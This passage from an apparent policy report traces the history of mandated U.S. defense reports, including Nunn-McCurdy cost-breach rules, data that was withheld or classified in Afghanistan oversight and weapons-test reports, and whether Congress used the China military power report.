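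The reporting requirement expired on December 31, 2000, the end date Congress had set in the original law. The National Academies, drawing on a later review by Popper and Wagner, concluded that the reports seemed to have had no formal effect on federal technology policy, although people involved in the reports said federal agencies and state governments had used them. RAND had helped write the reports, so its researchers had little reason to understate their influence. The largest technology initiative of the following years was in nanotechnology, which wasn't a focus of the 1998 edition. White House officials had begun discussing it separately around the same time.

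Congress had tried to connect the reports to action. Under a 1991 law that still appears in the U.S. Code, the President must develop a research strategy for each critical technology he designates, beginning with those in the latest biennial report. Each strategy should include goals and five years of budget estimates. But the law sets no deadline for completing a strategy. It requires the President to send Congress a copy of each one, "if any", so a President could meet that reporting requirement without completing any.

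The government has since started making these lists again. NNCTA compared three from 2022 and 2023, by the White House, the Pentagon and Congress, and found significant overlap in 11 of 18 categories. All three include artificial intelligence, but the Pentagon groups it with autonomy under "Trusted AI and autonomy", while the White House lists autonomous systems separately. Anyone totaling federal spending on AI from these lists would face the same problem auditors found in 1992.

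### Weapon cost reports and the Nunn-McCurdy rule

The Pentagon created the Selected Acquisition Reports on major weapon programs for its own managers. Congress made the reports mandatory in 1975, but for several years afterward, no one was required to act when a report showed that a weapon's price had risen sharply.

In the early 1980s, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy persuaded Congress to make the Pentagon notify it when a weapon's unit cost rises more than a set percentage above its baseline. If the increase passes a higher threshold, the Secretary of Defense must also certify that the program deserves to continue.

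The rule uses two measures of unit cost. One divides the whole cost of the program, including development and construction, by the number of weapons. The other divides only the cost of buying the weapons by that number. If the Pentagon spends $1 billion developing a missile and then buys 100 at $10 million each, the program cost is $2 billion, or $20 million per missile, and the procurement cost is $10 million per missile. A program is in breach if either measure crosses the threshold.

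Both measures adjust for inflation, but the whole-program measure also depends on how many units are bought. If the Pentagon buys only 50 of those missiles, the program cost per missile rises 50 percent, to $30 million, although nothing has become more expensive to build. The Zumwalt destroyer program breached the rule in 2010 largely because the Navy had cut its planned purchase from ten ships to three. The notice to Congress was correct, but it was not evidence of poor work at the shipyard.

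### How rebaselining hid growth

For more than two decades, the rule compared a weapon's cost only with its current baseline, which the Pentagon could replace. The Pentagon had legitimate reasons to do this, such as a major redesign that made the old design's budget useless for managing the program. But each new baseline reset the reported cost growth to zero. In 2005, GAO reported that the Pentagon had rebaselined the F-22 fighter 14 times.

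Officials could keep a program below the threshold indefinitely by resetting the baseline after each small cost increase. Suppose a weapon costs 100 and the threshold for notifying Congress is 15 percent. The cost rises by 14 percent, and the Pentagon adopts the new figure as the baseline. After four such increases, the weapon costs 169 and Congress has received no notice.

In the NDAA for fiscal year 2006, Congress kept the test against the current baseline and added one against the original baseline. It gave the new test higher thresholds: 30 percent for a "significant" breach, which requires notice, and 50 percent for a "critical" breach, which also requires certification. The table applies both tests to a weapon that was originally supposed to cost 100. The Pentagon later reset the baseline to 140, and the weapon now costs 155.

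| | Test against current baseline | Test against original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 140 | 100 |
| Growth at a cost of 155 | 11% | 55% |
| Significant breach | 15%, or a cost of 161 | 30%, or a cost of 130 |
| Critical breach | 25%, or a cost of 175 | 50%, or a cost of 150 |
| Result | No breach | Critical breach |

Under the old rule, this weapon's cost would have seemed reasonably well controlled. Congress might have heard about the rise from 100 to 140 at the time, if it came in one jump, but the new baseline would then have removed that rise from the calculation. Under the 2006 rule, the earlier growth still counts, and the Secretary of Defense has to justify the program.

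The correction was incomplete. Congress let programs that were already more than 50 percent over their original baselines in January 2006 treat their current baselines as original, so their earlier cost growth no longer counted. The Pentagon can also still revise the original baseline after a critical breach, but only after the increase has become public and the Secretary has defended the program by certifying it.

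Under a stricter law Congress passed in 2009, the Pentagon must find the root cause of a critical breach and presume that it will terminate the program unless the Secretary certifies, among other things, that the program is essential to national security and that no acceptable alternative would cost less. The Secretary must also withdraw the program's earlier approval to enter full development.

Even so, the Pentagon has rarely canceled programs over these breaches. GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 major programs between 1997 and 2009, and only a few of those programs were canceled. One reason is that cost growth is usually reported late. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that, historically, most of it is reported after the critical design review, when engineers should have a stable design. By then the Pentagon has spent years and often billions of dollars on the new weapon, and the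 one it would replace is closer to wearing out.

### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel program is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, along with its silos and command centers. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the program's cost had grown by at least 37 percent, a critical breach. In July 2024, after a full review, the Pentagon put the total cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate of roughly $78 billion. Most of the increase came from the silos, launch centers and cables, not the missile.

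The Pentagon certified the Sentinel program as essential and continued it, but withdrew its development approval and ordered a restructuring. The Air Force had planned to reuse the old silos, but concluded in 2025 that it would have to dig mostly new ones. GAO reported the same year that the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, might have to remain in use until 2050. In February 2026 the Air Force said it expected to complete the restructuring by the end of that year and to have the first Sentinels in service in the early 2030s.

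Sentinel doesn't show whether the 2006 amendment works, because the program was still on its first baseline. Measuring against the current or the original baseline gave the same result, so the 1980s rule would also have flagged the cost increase. The case does show how much the rule can make the Pentagon disclose. The Pentagon had to produce a new estimate, explain the increase and reconsider a mistaken plan to reuse old silos, but it didn't have to stop the program.

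The amendment will matter more if costs rise again. Suppose the Pentagon sets both baselines at $141 billion and the estimate then grows by another 10 percent, to $155 billion. That increase would not be a breach under either test, although the program would cost twice the 2020 estimate. (The legal test uses cost per missile, but the arithmetic is the same if the number of missiles doesn't change.) Readers who want to calculate the full increase would have to keep their own record of the 2020 figure.

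### Why Congress repaired the cost rule and the list decayed

The simplest explanation is that once a weapon's cost passed the threshold, a named official had to act by a deadline, so a misleading baseline could let the Pentagon avoid a decision that Congress wanted it to make. Nobody had to do anything when a technology joined the MCTL or when its threshold went out of date. An old entry on microprocessors was embarrassing, but Commerce could keep using its own list.

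Judging by the audits, lack of money alone probably doesn't explain the disuse. If it did, doubling the budget should have brought some export officials back, but they stayed away even after the Pentagon doubled it and updated every section. Money does explain much of why the updates stopped when they did. But the sums were tiny by Pentagon standards, and a program is easy to cut when its main intended users say they don't miss it. Disuse may have contributed to the loss of funding, as well as the reverse, although no auditor established that.

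The export control lists are a closer comparison to the MCTL than weapon cost reports are, because they cover many of the same technologies. Exporters who ignore them can face fines or prison. Officials told the DOD Inspector General that they add a technology to the list of controlled weapons when it becomes important enough, whereas the MCTL had followed a two-year schedule. They considered the export lists the better reference, partly because of a recent overhaul. The penalties probably helped keep those lists current, but so did the overhaul, which the President backed, and the permanent licensing staff in two departments. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

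The weapon cost rule may have succeeded because cost is easier to measure, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Unit cost is measured in dollars, so Congress could write a threshold into law and an auditor could check the calculation. "Militarily critical" has no unit of measurement, and even the working groups interpreted the term differently. The weapon cost rule had both a measurable trigger and a consequence, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

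The 1991 law on technology strategies offers a little evidence here. It imposed an official duty but set no measurable trigger or deadline, and the reports it relied on had no evident formal effect on policy. This suggests that ordering someone to act isn't enough if nobody can tell when the duty has begun or whether it has been met.

A report can find readers even if ignoring it has no legal consequences. The anti-tamper office used the MCTL because its staff needed a common reference for their daily work. But these readers didn't control the list's budget, and when the updates stopped, the Defense Security Service began planning its own replacement.

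Attaching consequences to a figure can also lead officials to report it less honestly. A high cost figure brought criticism before the Nunn-McCurdy rule, but afterward it could bring a formal review and even cancellation. Program officials therefore had more reason to welcome a new baseline or to keep estimated cost growth just below 15 percent. Congress took more than 20 years to add the second test, which uses the original baseline, even though the Pentagon had those baselines on file the whole time.

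## What was lost when report data became classified or restricted

Rebaselining at least left the old figures on file, but readers can't check a figure once it's removed from the public report. Since 2008, American military officials have withdrawn previously public figures on Afghan forces, weapon tests and the condition of Navy ships. Some of the data became public again, usually after Congress or a watchdog complained.

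Officials can withdraw a figure without classifying it, by marking it unclassified but not for release or by no longer collecting it.

### Afghan forces

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) got most of its figures on the Afghan army and police from the American military command in Kabul. The command could therefore control much of what SIGAR published about those forces.

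The command first used that power in January 2015, when SIGAR had to put most of its data on Afghan forces in a classified annex. Newspapers criticized the decision, and the command partly reversed it within days. Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data* (2015) includes the command's explanation that its staff had mixed releasable data with classified data on the forces' readiness to fight, and had since separated them. SIGAR published the unclassified figures by early March.

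The command withdrew data again in October 2017. SIGAR (2017) listed each withheld item in a table of 33 rows. The command had delivered the data for 26 rows as unclassified on September 21, then classified it on October 15, about two weeks before publication.

| Data withheld from October 2017 | What the public could still see | Status in April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strength of the Afghan forces | Approximate totals | National totals public again from April 2018 |
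| Casualties | General trends | Still withheld |
| Readiness of army and police equipment | Readiness of air force aircraft | Still withheld |
| Performance assessments of the army, police and ministries | Nothing that quarter | Still withheld |

A military spokesman told NPR that the Afghan government had asked for the secrecy and, as a sovereign nation, had the right to it. SIGAR's table lists that reason only for casualties. For the other 32 rows, it lists a "new interpretation" of the classification guide of Resolute Support, the NATO mission in Afghanistan.

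Readers could still learn a good deal from the rounded totals. NPR's *U.S. Military Withholds Key Measures Of Afghan War* (2017) reported a force of about 320,000, roughly 9,000 fewer than in the previous quarter. SIGAR could no longer publish the force's strength as a percentage of its target, and the target became classified if it appeared beside the actual number. But the target of 352,000 had been public for years, so anyone who remembered it could calculate that the force was at about 91 percent of its target.

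Congress still received the exact figures in a classified annex. Many congressional staff members couldn't read it, according to Long War Journal's *US military blocks release of key Afghan force development data* (2018). The public couldn't find the same kinds of data in the other main oversight report on the war either, because the Lead Inspector General for Overseas Contingency Operations had lost permission to publish them and moved them to a classified appendix.

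Negotiation allowed SIGAR to publish an exact total for Afghan force strength again in April 2018. According to SIGAR (2018), Inspector General John Sopko raised the restrictions with General John Nicholson, the American commander, in February. Nicholson maintained that he had to respect Afghan requests about Afghan data, but he wrote to the Afghan national security adviser asking for the release of 18 of 29 types of information.

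SIGAR printed an incorrect total of 296,409 and warned that the force was shrinking sharply. In May the Pentagon corrected the number to 313,728, according to Inside Defense's *DOD corrects Afghan end-strength figures reported to SIGAR*. The rounded figure from the previous October had given readers a better idea of the force's size than 296,409 did.

Casualty totals never returned in the same form. The public part of SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) states that Afghan casualties from December 2018 through February 2019 were about 31 percent higher than a year earlier. Without the earlier total, a reader can't tell whether that means hundreds more casualties or thousands.

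#### The count of districts

From January 2016, SIGAR also published how many of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts the government and the insurgents held. Regional commanders in the NATO mission rated each district on a five-point scale, from insurgent control to government control. They considered governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications, but had no formula for combining them and relied on their own judgment.

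In January 2018 the Pentagon told SIGAR not to publish the latest count of districts under government and insurgent control, although the count was unclassified. SIGAR disclosed the instruction in its report. Defense Secretary James Mattis soon told a House committee that the restriction had been "a mistake", as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported, and on February 15 the command formally withdrew it. The command then released more than it had held back, including a map and a rating for every district. SIGAR's (2018) addendum shows the government controlling or influencing 55.8 percent of districts, the lowest share since the series began. The insurgents' share had doubled since 2015, to 14.3 percent.

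The restriction may have been a clerical error, but the series ended soon afterward anyway. The command made its last assessment in October 2018, when the government's share was 54 percent, down from 72 percent in November 2015, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have A Key Data Point*. The following spring, the command told SIGAR that it had stopped because the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander. The Pentagon added that the ratings were partly subjective.

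They were, and SIGAR had said so itself. But in November 2017 Nicholson had used the same assessments to set a public goal of government control over 80 percent of the population by the end of 2019. The last published figure was about 63 percent. The military offered no replacement for the assessments. Heather Robinson, who wrote SIGAR's security chapters, explained on SIGAR's podcast *Operation Oversight* (2019) that the military usually dropped a measure when it had a better one.

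SIGAR relied on counts of violence instead. The monthly average of enemy attacks was 19 percent higher than in the previous reporting period, and a project that collects news reports of armed clashes recorded 39 percent more incidents than in the same winter months a year earlier. Readers could tell from these counts that the war was getting worse, but not who controlled the territory.

Ending the count of who controlled each district did more lasting damage than classifying it would have done. The Pentagon can declassify a figure years later, but the command told SIGAR that it no longer tracked district control in any product. Historians will therefore have no official district control ratings for most of the three years before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

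Most of the data classified in 2017 could still have been released after the collapse. In his October 2021 speech, *Unanswered Questions and Why We Need To Know The Answers*, Sopko (2021) asked for it and pointed out that the Pentagon had restricted much of it at the request of the Afghan government, which no longer existed. The leaders of the House oversight committee, from both parties, had also formally requested it. Sopko thought the data contained nearly everything a reader needed to judge whether the Afghan forces were a real fighting force or "a house of cards".

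He may be right, but he was speaking with hindsight. For years, SIGAR had been publishing evidence of corruption, nonexistent "ghost" soldiers and dependence on American air power. Members of Congress could also have read the missing figures in the annexes, though less easily.

### The weapons test report

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports each year on whether weapons work in realistic tests, and had always produced the report in a form the public could read. In December 2021 Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, announced that the fiscal 2021 edition would come in two versions. He wanted to give Congress details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021).

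The public version of the report, released in January 2022, left out performance data on more than 20 weapon programs, including the Navy's Ford-class aircraft carriers, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Congress and government staff could read the fuller version, which the Pentagon marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that can be read without a clearance but that officials may not publish.

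The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained the restricted version, and Inside Defense (2022) posted it beside the public one. That gave outsiders a rare chance to see what officials had removed. Breaking Defense (2022) compared the chapters on the F-35 fighter and found that the biggest difference was in the "broad details about negative performance". The public chapter omitted, for example, the number of known deficiencies, which earlier editions had made public.

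This doesn't prove that the office wanted to hide failures, because an enemy would be most interested in a weapon's weak points. But the office could publish a bare count of deficiencies without revealing what they are, and taxpayers could follow that count to see whether the contractor is fixing deficiencies faster than testers find new ones.

In February 2022 the House Oversight Democrats (2022) called the public version "significantly watered down", and Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to the Pentagon to object. The next edition, in January 2023, was a single public report. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023), Nickolas Guertin, the new director, credited consultation with Congress for the change but still defended the earlier practice. Readers could again learn, for example, that most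 soldiers who tried the Army's new combat goggles had at least one symptom such as nausea, eyestrain or dizziness, and that they preferred their existing equipment.

The improvement was incomplete. In *F-35 The Part-Time Fighter Jet*, POGO called the unclassified F-35 material for 2023 "rather thin" and presumed that the rest was in a classified version.

A bigger threat to the report came in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, in a memo quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The office previously had 126 authorized civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to the audit,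 troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", a phrase quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

If a shortfall is never documented, it won't appear in any version of the report, public or secret. The office still published its fiscal 2025 annual report in March 2026, but it had dropped more than a third of the programs it oversaw. The number fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August, or from 251 to 152, according to POGO.

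On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon called a "proactive measure" for operational security. The files were still on the site on August 17 for anyone who knew the address or found them with a search engine, and POGO had collected copies. Removing the links therefore made the old reports harder to find but did not keep them from a determined adversary.

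Warren and other members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports, citing the law that created the office. If the director's annual report is classified or controlled, the law also requires a version that is neither. But the law doesn't clearly prevent a repeat of January 2022, because it doesn't specify which results the public version must include.

### Navy ship inspections

The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examines each ship's condition every few years, including its engines, weapons and safety equipment. In the spring of 2008, the press reported that inspectors had judged two warships, the cruiser *Chosin* and the destroyer *Stout*, unfit for combat. The Navy then classified the inspection results, arguing that an enemy could use them. Members of Congress could still get the results, but the public could no longer follow the condition of a particular ship.

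Ten years later, Congress restored part of the information by law. After two Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, Congress used the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 to require an annual inspection report that the Navy could release without redactions. The report had to give the number and types of ships inspected and compare the condition of the fleet's main systems with their condition over the previous five years.

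Congress didn't restore the results for individual ships. This was a reasonable compromise, because fleet-wide trends can show whether maintenance is improving without revealing to an enemy which destroyer has a broken radar. But an average can hide a few ships in terrible condition, and two such ships had put the inspections in the news in 2008.

### How a public report can use secret sources

A public report can draw on classified information without revealing all of it. The Pentagon's China military power report uses the usual methods for doing this, except one.

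| Method | Use in the China report | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Chinese military spending of $304 billion to $377 billion in 2024 | A real change can stay within the range |
| Rounded figure | A warhead stockpile in the "low 600s" | Small changes disappear |
| Declassified judgment | China has probably loaded more than 100 new silos with missiles | The reader can't check the evidence |
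| Classified annex | Allowed but not required since at least 2022 | The public can't see what it contains |
| List of items that must stay public | None; the law lists topics, not the facts to publish about each | Officials can move a figure to the annex |

Rounding can protect a source as well as a fact. If the Pentagon knew from a stolen document that China had exactly 617 warheads and published that number, Chinese investigators would realize that someone had seen the inventory and could start looking for the person. An estimate in the "low 600s" could have come from satellite pictures, a spy or an educated guess.

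Analysts round figures to keep adversaries from learning how good the intelligence is, but they also round because they are unsure, and the reader usually can't tell which reason applies. A stated margin of error would help, although it could give adversaries the same information.

A declassified judgment gives readers the conclusion without the evidence, so it is most useful when outsiders can test part of it, as they try to do with China's missile silos.

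An annex is the best way to keep detail available to Congress, but it helps only if members and their staff can read it. The Pentagon gave the armed services committees only brief access to one highly classified report on F-35 testing, according to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*. The Pentagon approved full production of the aircraft about a month after the report came out.

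Listing in law the items that a report must make public limits what officials can withhold. The ship inspection law has a short list, and a proposed report on AI would also have to keep certain items unclassified. Such lists are hard to write because Congress has to decide in advance which facts will be safe to publish.

### The arguments for and against withholding

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan in 2015, had a strong case for keeping data on Afghan forces secret. Afghan troops were doing most of the fighting and helping to protect Americans. A Taliban commander who knew which units were short of soldiers or working vehicles would know where to attack. Campbell's command noted that the United States classifies readiness reports on its own forces, so it would have been hard to explain to Afghan soldiers why their weaknesses should be public.

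Secrecy also protects the supply of information. By 2015 the Afghans provided most of the readiness data, in classified form. If the Americans had published it over their objections, the Afghans might have sent less data or reported less honestly. The risk is greater when information comes from a spy or an intercepted signal, because a government that discovers the source can cut it off, which makes later reports worse, including the classified ones. Publishing weapon test results raises a similar problem, since an enemy who learned that a missile fails against one kind of jamming would know which jammer to build.

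SIGAR's staff replied that releasing the data withheld in 2017 could not threaten the mission, because the data were one to three months old and didn't describe individual units. This argument is convincing for the total size of the Afghan forces but weaker for equipment, because the staff's own table describes a separate readiness percentage for each army corps. A corps had thousands of soldiers in one region, and its vehicles might have been in much the same condition three months later.

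Sopko made a different argument about the district count, telling Marine Corps Times that the Taliban "obviously know which districts they control" and that only American taxpayers didn't know (*Classified or nonexistent*). He was surely right about the districts, but the Taliban wouldn't necessarily have known how many of the army's trucks worked.

Officials can also claim that far too much information is dangerous. In 2021 the State Department asked SIGAR to consider about 2,400 redactions to protect Afghans from reprisals. The list included the name of Ashraf Ghani, the former president, and a reference to an army base in Alabama. SIGAR checked every item and accepted four. An outside reviewer might have accepted more, since SIGAR was judging requests to censor its own work, but it is hard to believe that one would have accepted most of them. Sopko had been more accommodating at the height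 of the evacuation, when he agreed to take reports offline temporarily. The public lost little because SIGAR later reviewed and restored them.

Several of the figures officials withheld were embarrassing, such as the record-low share of districts under government control and the F-35's deficiencies. Information about a weak army or a faulty aircraft is also useful to an enemy, so an honest official and a self-serving one might classify the same figure. The motive matters less if the person deciding has no stake in the figure, but in Afghanistan, the command training the Afghan forces also decided whether the public could see how well those forces were performing.

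Outsiders don't know what the withheld Afghan figures were, and they can't tell whether withholding them prevented any attacks. SIGAR had published many of these figures for years before 2017, and its staff saw no threat in them, but the Taliban were unlikely to reveal which American reports they found useful.

These are also cases that somebody noticed. SIGAR listed the data it had lost, and the test office announced its restricted version in advance. The China report doesn't list withheld data, so readers couldn't tell whether the Pentagon had classified the navy figures missing from the 2025 edition or cut them for length.

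## Whether Congress used the reports and whether they changed policy

Congress has fought to keep many of its mandated reports, but there is little evidence of how often its members read them. The best-known forecast in the China military power report, that China would have 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, entered the debate over American nuclear forces, where it was used mostly as an argument by people who already wanted more of those forces.

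### How many reports there are

GAO's *Analysis of Requirements for Recurring Reports to the Congress* (1980) counted 2,039 requirements across the government and found that only 14 seemed to overlap. By March 1992 there were 3,719, according to GAO's *Congressional Reports* (1992).

Part of that growth came from changes in what GAO counted. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) put the number of requirements at 2,680, which was 641 more than the first count 19 months earlier, and the reported yearly cost had risen from about $20 million to more than $80 million. Congress could hardly have added that many requirements and quadrupled the cost in that time. GAO had begun to include items it used to leave out, such as one-time reports and notifications, and the costs were unverified agency estimates.

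Some of the growth in reports was real. The Clerk of the House kept a narrower list, limited to reports that laws required for Congress as a whole, which grew from 197 entries in 1930 to 759 in 1970 and 1,566 in 1980.

The Pentagon's own data show a similar rise, from 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal year 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). Those counts include both briefings and reports, whether required by law or requested in committee documents. Even so, the China report competes for attention with more than a thousand new requests in a single year.

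### How late they arrive

For its 1981 report, GAO compared the deadlines and arrival dates of 1,132 reports due in fiscal year 1979. Half arrived more than 180 days late, and only 22 percent arrived within 30 days of the deadline. GAO wrote that a report arriving after the decision it was meant to inform is "of marginal utility at best". Congress was partly to blame for the delays because it had written deadlines as vague as "from time to time".

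Nobody followed up on late reports or monitored how Congress used the ones it received. The White House budget office checked some drafts for conflicts with the president's policies, but it didn't compare them with what the law required. GAO recommended a system to track reports and their use. It later closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented" because it had decided to stop maintaining the database needed for follow-up.

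Forty years later, the Pentagon had a system for tracking reports but didn't use it consistently to measure lateness. Officials told GAO that the system sometimes still listed a report as late after Congress had received it, because no one had closed the entry. The Pentagon's legislative office could take three to six months to find new requirements in the laws and assign them. Other Pentagon offices searched the same laws themselves, often in days or weeks, so they could start writing sooner.

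The Pentagon delivered most of its reports to Congress on paper, and committee aides said they had no easy way to find earlier ones. An aide who wanted to compare this year's figure with last year's might first have to search for the earlier report. The China report is easier to find than most because outsiders have archived every edition.

### Attempts to cut the number

By 1928, when the law required 303 reports, members of Congress were complaining about the number. They abolished 128 that session. Fiorello La Guardia, then a congressman from New York, wanted to "abolish 300 of them and leave three" (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026, *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*). The main later attempts to cut reports had mixed results.

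| Attempt | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1973 | GAO asked committees which reports they could do without | 54 of about 750 |
| Act of 1980 | GAO and the White House budget office cooperated on a list | 53 requirements ended and 41 changed |
| Act of 1986 | Agencies proposed changes to 240 requirements | Congress changed 23 of them |
| Act of 1995 | Regular reports on a 1993 list would end unless Congress exempted or restored them | Many ended, but at least 13 later laws restored some |
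| NDAA for fiscal year 2017 | Congress set an end date of December 31, 2021, for a long list of recurring Pentagon reports | Some ended, including the one on landmines |
| Yearly review, from 2011 | Agencies must identify outdated or duplicative reports | 523 new proposals by 2016; Congress had acted on 34 in 2014 |

The survey comes closest to measuring directly whether the reports were useful. GAO went through the inventory with the committees that received the reports, and the committees were willing to give up about 7 percent. This doesn't show that they read the other 93 percent, because a committee can keep a report at no expense to itself and may want it available in case a program goes wrong.

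The 1980s attempt failed in large part because agencies presented their case poorly. GAO's *Congressional Reports* (1988) found that 98 of the 240 proposals had no justification and 135 had a weak one. One agency proposed dropping a report because its information would appear in another report, which the agency had also proposed dropping. A Senate aide told GAO that only one of at least 29 agencies had contacted the committee responsible.

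Congress accepted five of the seven proposals that GAO considered well justified, and about 18 of the other 233. This suggests that committees listened to good arguments, but seven proposals are too few to prove it. The White House budget office worried that Congress might be "unable or unwilling" to consider even responsible proposals, and suggested giving every new requirement an expiration date.

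The 1995 law ended nearly all the regular reports on the House Clerk's January 1993 list unless Congress acted to keep them, after a grace period that eventually ran until May 2000. The China report was unaffected because Congress created it in 1999, after the list was made. Brass (2012), in *Reexamination of Agency Reporting Requirements*, describes how Congress then restored requirements in a series of laws. Congress exempted reports under budget laws as a group because a committee thought it impractical to pick them out of the list.

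Nobody knows how many reports the law ended for good, or how many of those the agencies had still been producing. Restoring a report takes more effort than declining to abolish one, so it is better evidence that somebody valued the report. But that might have been an industry group or the agency itself rather than a member of Congress who read it.

The savings were probably small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that another part of the 1995 bill, which ended or changed more than 200 reports, would save about $2 million a year. Agencies had already stopped producing some of the reports and reused old text in others, and they would keep collecting much of the information for their own purposes.

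Congress tried to cut Pentagon reports in the NDAA for fiscal year 2017, but it also kept adding new requirements, which had defeated earlier efforts. It gave the listed reports five more years, and in just one of those years it sent the Pentagon the 1,429 new requirements. Many were for one-time reports or briefings, but these still took up officials' time.

Congress had also set up a yearly review, which began in 2011. According to GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017), the White House budget office published agencies' proposals only every other year. It put them on a website, although the law required them to be in the president's budget, where members would have been more likely to see them. Of the proposals published in 2016, 265 were repeats. Ho and colleagues note that a 2024 law, the Eliminate Useless Reports Act, now requires agencies to list such proposals in the documents that justify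 their budget requests.

### Whether anyone reads them

There seems to be no statistical study of how often members of Congress or their staff use mandated reports. In its 1981 review, GAO deliberately did not examine the reports' use, usefulness or effect on legislation.

The closest evidence comes from the states. Ho and colleagues used an AI tool to search the laws of all 50 states for reporting requirements, then examined records and surveyed agencies in a few of them. In California, about 30 percent of the recurring reports that agencies still owe may never have been filed. Some reports are downloaded five times a year and others tens of thousands of times, and the number of downloads has no sensible relation to what a report costs. One report takes 3,500 hours of staff time and more than $870,000 to produce.

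Downloads are a crude measure because they don't show who read a report. One of those five readers could be the aide who drafts the next bill, and most of the tens of thousands could be students. Four Maryland agencies recommended ending nearly 20 percent of their reports, but agencies have a reason to want fewer because they have to write them. The study also estimates that reports could cost the federal government more than $1 billion a year, but this could be far off because it builds on unverified figures that agencies gave GAO in the 1980s.

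Researchers can measure the influence of other kinds of oversight. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, by Ban and Hill, found that agencies' improper payments, such as those made to the wrong person or in the wrong amount, declined after congressional hearings. The researchers could compare cases because improper payments can be counted and occur at many agencies. The China report's influence is harder to measure because there is only one such report and nobody can count how well informed China policy is.

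A report can also have influence even if no member of Congress reads it. Brass lists other intended readers, including the public, other agencies and the reporting agency's own staff. A journalist or an interest group may find something alarming and bring it to Congress. An agency may also fix a problem to avoid having to report it, and the published text would not show that influence.

### The warhead forecast and American nuclear forces

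On November 3, 2021, the Pentagon first published its forecast of at least 1,000 Chinese nuclear warheads by 2030. Researchers outside government had already found China's new missile silos that summer, and in August Admiral Charles Richard, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, had publicly called the build-up a "strategic breakout". The report didn't cause the alarm, but it changed how people described the danger by giving them a number and a date. A classified estimate couldn't have had that effect, because nobody could have quoted it in a public debate.

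The report played little part in hearings. Senators could question the head of Strategic Command, who had access to the intelligence behind the report and to newer information. When General Cotton, who then held that post, forecast in 2025 that China's stockpile would triple, he used terms that the latest edition didn't. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy had repeated the report's 1,000 figure in October 2022, but that is weak evidence of influence because the Pentagon also wrote the report.

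**In law**, Congress used the NDAA for fiscal year 2022 to create a commission on America's strategic posture. The act also required Strategic Command to notify Congress if China overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles, in launchers for them, or in the warheads they carried. The silos are a likelier cause of these provisions than the forecast. The act became law on December 27, 2021, less than eight weeks after the Pentagon published the forecast, but both armed services committees had approved their drafts by September, before the forecast appeared.

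In January 2023 Strategic Command gave notice that China now had more launchers than the United States. Senior Republicans on the armed services committees immediately used the notice to argue for changes to American nuclear forces. The notice came from a separate legal requirement, so they would have had the same argument without the China report. The notice was more useful to its readers than the forecast in one respect, because it had a defined trigger.

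The clearest case in the budget is a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which the first Trump administration proposed in 2018, mainly in response to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, but Congress kept funding it. In October 2023 the strategic posture commission urged the country to prepare to deter China and Russia at the same time. Two months later Congress ordered the Pentagon to make the missile a formal program and have it ready by 2034. By then the Pentagon's forecast of China's warheads had given the missile's supporters an argument besides Russia's weapons, but they had wanted the missile before the forecast.

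The report clearly played no part in the decision to buy the Sentinel missile, the largest purchase in the nuclear program. The Pentagon had been planning the missile for years before it published its first estimate of China's stockpile, and it awarded the development contract a week after that, on September 8, 2020.

Without the China report, members of Congress would probably have quoted different numbers but funded much the same weapons. The report may have had a slower effect, with 25 years of editions helping to persuade both parties to take China's military seriously, but China's actions over those years also helped persuade them.

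### Why influence is hard to prove

China's silos led the Pentagon to raise its forecast and members of Congress to worry about American forces. The report and policy would therefore have changed together even if no member had opened the report. To separate the report's effect from that of China's buildup, a researcher would need a year in which China's forces changed and the Pentagon said nothing, or one in which the Pentagon changed its estimate and China's forces stayed the same.

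The publication dates give a little evidence about whether the reports influenced Congress. The 2024 edition came out on December 18, 2024, the day the Senate gave final approval to that year's NDAA. The 2025 edition came out five days after the president signed the next one. Both were too late to affect the NDAA of their own year. They could have influenced the following year's, but by then members had newer testimony and briefings.

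Quoting a report in a hearing doesn't prove that it changed votes, since a senator who already favors a missile will look for figures that support it. A member who opposed the missile, read the report and changed sides would be better evidence, but members seldom say that a report changed their vote.

Outdated numbers can show where a speaker got a figure. Giselle Donnelly, who drafted the original China clause, was still using the forecast of 1,500 warheads in The Bulwark two years after its only appearance in the report. A search of hearing transcripts for that figure could show how widely and for how long speakers use the report's numbers, but not whether the report persuaded anyone.

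### *Soviet Military Power* and the Reagan budgets

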